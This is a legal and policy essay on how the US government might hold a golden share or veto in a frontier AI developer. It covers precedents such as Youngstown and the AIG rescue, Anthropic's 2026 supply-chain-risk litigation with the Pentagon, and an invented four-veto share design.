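Germany privatised Deutsche Telekom in 1996 but kept a large stake. According to R Street, the company used its political backing to protect its old copper network from competition, and Germany fell behind in broadband while Scandinavia moved ahead. But the Swedish and Norwegian states also owned large parts of their main telephone companies, Telia and Telenor, so state ownership alone cannot explain Germany's delay. A former monopoly has reason to protect its old network whoever owns the shares, and differences in competition policy may matter more than ownership.

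Airbus is a better example of political interference. European governments created the consortium in the 1970s to challenge American aircraft makers, and spread its work among their countries. In 2006 production problems delayed its A380 airliner by more than two years. When the company had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose them. The chief executive called such interference "a poison". But R Street accepts that Airbus built competitive aircraft and broke Boeing's dominance, which private investors had not done.

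These governments had votes, board seats and local jobs to defend. Their record is therefore most relevant to Sanders's bill, under which directors would have to promote worker welfare at companies planning to automate work. It is much less relevant to a stake on the terms of the Intel deal. The European evidence on whether state shareholdings lower a company's value is mixed.

Finally, R Street argues that AI development depends on speed, talent and risk-taking, which it expects state ownership to suppress. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. It took money from several state investors in 2026 and remained one of China's leading developers, but its founder gave them almost no control.

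## Legal routes and limits for an American golden share in an AI developer

The government would get shares by voluntary agreement under OpenAI's 5% offer and by statute under Senator Sanders's bill. It can also attach conditions to a contract or something else a company wants from it, or to its approval of a foreign investment. Any of these routes could give the government a share, a board seat or a veto.

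| Route | Who must agree | Main grounds for a legal challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary bargain and charter amendment | The board, usually the shareholders, and any class of shareholders whose special rights would suffer | The directors gave away too much, or officials used unlawful threats |
| Condition on a contract, loan or permit | The company and the agency | Congress never authorised the demand, or the condition violates a constitutional right |
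| Condition on a foreign investment | The investor, the company and the government | Mainly unfair procedure |
| Statute | Congress and the president, but not the company | Taking property without compensation, restricting speech, or punishing one named company |

### Why a president cannot simply order it

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because he feared that a strike would interrupt weapons production. The companies' managers continued to run the mills, but on the government's behalf.

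The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes and decided against it.

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president had the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when defying its wishes. When Congress had said nothing, he thought the extent of the president's power was uncertain.

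A presidential order that made an AI developer issue a golden share would probably fail, because no statute clearly authorises such an order. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. The Cairo Review notes that the Biden administration also used it in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results. Neither power resembles a permanent veto over a company's decisions. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence. A president acting under a law that expressly allowed nationalization would be in a much stronger legal position.

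### A voluntary bargain

A developer that agreed to a golden share would normally create it by amending its charter. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would probably let them pass or defeat the amendment, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust might get a separate vote if it harmed the Trust's rights. At OpenAI, the foundation could block an amendment that particularly harmed its Class N stock.

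Some charters let the board issue preferred shares on whatever terms it chooses. A board with that power could create a golden share without a shareholder vote, unless another class of stock had a right to object.

The government would be wise to put its vetoes in the charter rather than in an ordinary contract. In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, a Delaware judge held that a contract giving the founder a long list of consent rights took too much power from the board. The judge noted that the company could have attached many of the same rights to a single preferred share. Delaware's legislature then changed the law to permit such contracts, but a charter provision is still harder for a later board to remove.

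Shareholders could sue the directors for giving up control for too little in return. The directors would have a good defence if they had no personal interest in the deal, took proper advice and obtained something valuable, such as clear rules on when the government may delay a release. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also cite its public purpose.

If officials threatened a developer for opposing government policy, it could make a claim similar to the one in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York official whom it accused of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views. But a company that has given in to a threat and signed an agreement has little reason to sue, and its shareholders may not be able to sue in its place.

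### The government's 79.9% of AIG

The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how hard it can be to challenge a government demand for shares. On 16 September 2008, with AIG close to bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion in return for 79.9% of the company. The board accepted that day. AIG later issued preferred stock with 79.9% of the votes to a trust for the Treasury's benefit, without a shareholder vote.

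Starr International, a large AIG shareholder led by the company's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued over the government's acquisition of the shares. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take them. The law allowed it to make emergency loans and charge interest, but not to demand ownership. AIG's agreement did not make the demand lawful, because a company's consent cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

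Wheeler nevertheless awarded nothing. Without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing by keeping a fifth of the company.

In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim. It held that the right to sue belonged to AIG, because the new stock had harmed shareholders only through their ownership of the company. AIG's board had already declined to sue. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had acted lawfully, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

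*Starr* therefore leaves no binding rule on whether the government may demand shares in return for a loan. Given Wheeler's reasoning, though, an agency that wanted a golden share in return for a loan to build data centres should identify the statute that lets it ask for one. The Treasury had such authority when it bought shares in banks later in 2008, because Congress had passed a law for the purpose.

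### Unconstitutional conditions

Even with authority from Congress, an agency cannot attach whatever conditions it likes to a benefit. The government generally may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse to provide. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV abroad.

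The Supreme Court requires a condition on a building permit to address a harm from the project and to be roughly proportionate to that harm. If an AI developer wanted to build a data centre on a wetland, officials could require it to restore a similar wetland nearby, but not to give them a veto over its models. Courts have developed this test for land, however, and might give the government more freedom when it negotiates a loan or buys software.

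A permit to release a model would be a harder case. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require pesticide makers to give up some trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell their products. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. The Court distinguished the two cases partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous.

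A model that can help someone make a biological weapon seems closer to the pesticide, while one that only corrects spelling seems closer to the raisins. Either way, requiring a developer to hand over test results would be easier to defend than requiring it to hand over a share, because the results bear directly on whether the model is safe.

### Foreign investment

The government obtained its share in U.S. Steel by this route. The investor and the company both have to accept the terms, and as that case showed, they would have little chance of winning in court except on procedural grounds. A developer that raises its money from American investors can avoid this route.

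### A statute and the rule on takings

Congress could create the share without a company's agreement, or it could instead give a regulator the same veto over every frontier developer. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes a power to pause a model before public release if the model crosses a defined threshold of harm. No American regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos widely in April 2026. A general law would not rely on one company's judgement or require any company to change its charter.

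A statute imposing a golden share would have to comply with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The government normally has to pay if it takes ownership of something, however small. If it only restricts what owners may do, courts deciding whether it must pay usually consider how much value the owners lose, what they could reasonably have expected and what kind of restriction it is. Many regulations reduce a company's value without entitling it to payment.

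A compulsory golden share has features of both a taking and a regulation. The government acquires new property, but the existing shareholders keep all their shares and lose only some freedom over the company. The classification could greatly change what the government owes. Suppose a developer is worth $800 billion and the vetoes reduce its value by 1%. If a court treated the share as a taking, the government might owe $8 billion for a share with a face value of one dollar, because compensation depends on what the owners lose. If the court treated the vetoes as regulation, the owners would probably receive nothing for a 1% loss.

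Requiring a company to hand over ordinary shares would raise the question more directly, because it would transfer part of the company's value to the government. Calling the transfer a tax, as Sanders's bill does, might not prevent a challenge.

Requiring a developer to admit inspectors would usually carry less legal risk. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it indicated that the government could require reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a permit. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to an observer whom the government forced onto a company's board.

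### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The government can put heavy pressure on a developer without owning any part of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon (now the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

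Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

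On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave them three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if they refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

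Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

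The two laws led to two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered the law on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and had produced no evidence that Anthropic planned to interfere with it.

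Lin also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But the company lost its argument, based partly on *Youngstown*, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. *Youngstown* therefore protects a company better against seizure than against the loss of government customers.

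A week later, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). The designation under the other law, enacted in 2018, was still in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one.

That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that officials had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

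The two courts interpreted different definitions, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The courts did disagree about why officials acted. Lin had good reason to suspect punishment, since officials used the first announcements to attack Anthropic's ideology and bar it from work unrelated to military systems. The appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion, which is easier to explain as a dispute over contract terms.

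Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading lets officials use a security law to force contract terms on suppliers. Thayer (2026), presenting the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

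On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

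### What happens to a company that refuses a veto

A developer that refused a golden share could lose its government contracts, and courts would probably allow this if officials had a lawful reason. A punishment that went beyond those contracts would be easier to challenge, especially if officials announced it in response to public criticism.

The September ruling does not clearly allow the government to label a company a security risk for refusing to change its charter. Anthropic's restrictions affected what the military could do with Claude, whereas refusing to give the government a veto over a foreign sale would have little bearing on whether the software would work. However, an official could argue that any AI developer is a risk unless the government has a veto over its decisions, because every developer shapes its new models through training. If the ruling stands, the threat of such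 a label will be more credible.

A company may also suffer long before it wins in court. Lin blocked the measures in her case within weeks, after Anthropic presented evidence that they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller developer that depended on government work might have accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of waiting.

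*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests that Anthropic had a further defence under *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. The argument would be more useful against an order to build a particular model than against a veto, which would only stop a developer from releasing something.

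### A golden share with four vetoes

An invented example shows what a narrow American golden share might contain. The share is worth one dollar and carries no dividend or ordinary vote. An office that Congress has created for the purpose holds it and cannot sell it. The company must give the office 30 days' notice, with all the relevant facts, before it or any subsidiary does one of the following:

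1. Sells the company, most of its assets or more than 25% of its votes to a foreign buyer.
2. Moves the weights of a covered model outside the United States. (A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.)
3. Abolishes the board's safety committee, or reduces its powers, budget or access to information.
4. Releases a covered model that has failed the agreed safety test.

The company may go ahead unless the office objects in writing within the 30 days and explains how the plan would endanger national security or public safety. The company can ask a court to review the objection. These terms follow the Belgian golden shares that the EU's Court of Justice upheld. The office must also consent to any change in the terms, and the share expires after ten years unless Congress renews it.

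The veto over foreign sales is fairly clear, because lawyers already have detailed definitions of foreign ownership. It is also easy to enforce, because a merger requires formal documents and the charter can void any merger the office has objected to. To cover purchases on the stock market, the charter should remove the voting rights of any foreign holding above 25%. The veto adds only a little to CFIUS's existing powers. Its main political danger is that officials might demand unrelated favours for letting a sale proceed, as British ministers obtained promises about jobs when BP bought Britoil. A court could strike down an objection based on such a demand, but a company in a hurry might agree to the demand.

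The veto over moving weights abroad would apply to many routine transfers. Developers keep copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, so the terms would need an exception for secure sites that the company controls. The terms should also cover slightly altered copies, or the company could avoid the veto by making a small change to a model before sending it abroad. Publishing weights on the internet also sends them abroad, so the veto would let the government stop a company like Meta from releasing an open model. Congress should decide whether it wants the government to have that power before anyone signs the charter.

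A veto over transfers of model weights would be much harder to enforce than a veto over a sale of the company. A court can void a merger, but it cannot ensure that a foreign buyer deletes its copy of the weights. The share would need large penalties and a right to seek an emergency court order, and even these would not stop a thief. Export controls could restrict many of the same transfers, and they would carry criminal penalties and apply to every developer. The Biden administration issued such a rule for the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.

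The safety committee is the easiest of the four to protect from abolition, since a charter can void a vote to dissolve it. A company could still weaken it by appointing loyal or inattentive members, which is harder to prevent. The terms could require a minimum number of members with no other ties to the company, a full-time staff and direct access to outside evaluators. The office has little scope for political abuse as long as it cannot choose the members. It could still obstruct a sensible reform, such as replacing the committee with a stronger independent body.

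The release veto matters most for safety and would be the hardest to write. "Failed the agreed test" is clear only if the terms specify who runs the test, which version of the model is tested, which safeguards are switched on, and what score counts as failure. For example, evaluators might give the model 200 tasks that test whether it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and fail it if it succeeds at more than two. Terms this specific would prevent a company from repeating the test until the model passed, or from releasing a different version from the one it had submitted.

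The test would soon become outdated and need changing. If the government could change it alone, it could make the test impossible to pass, and the veto would become a general licensing power. If the company had to agree, it could refuse to make the test harder. An independent technical panel could update the test each year and publish the results. The terms should limit the test to named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so that officials could not add a test for political bias.

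"Release" needs as careful a definition as "deployment" in Wills's proposal, since it should also cover internal research use and supply to a few favoured customers. But if it covered all internal use, engineers could not run the model to fix the problem. A reasonable compromise would allow testing and repair in isolation but count any other use as a release.

As with weights, declaring an unauthorised release void would achieve little. A court could order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people had already downloaded. The company might also argue that a model is a form of speech and that the veto unlawfully censors it in advance. Courts have not settled that question. The argument would be weaker if the company had voluntarily put the veto in its charter than if Congress had imposed it.

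The office could also misuse its discretion by objecting when one company's model fails but letting a politically favoured rival release a similar one. Readers could not learn this from the office's written reasons, because it has to give them only when it objects. It should therefore also have to publish its reasons whenever it allows the release of a model that has failed.
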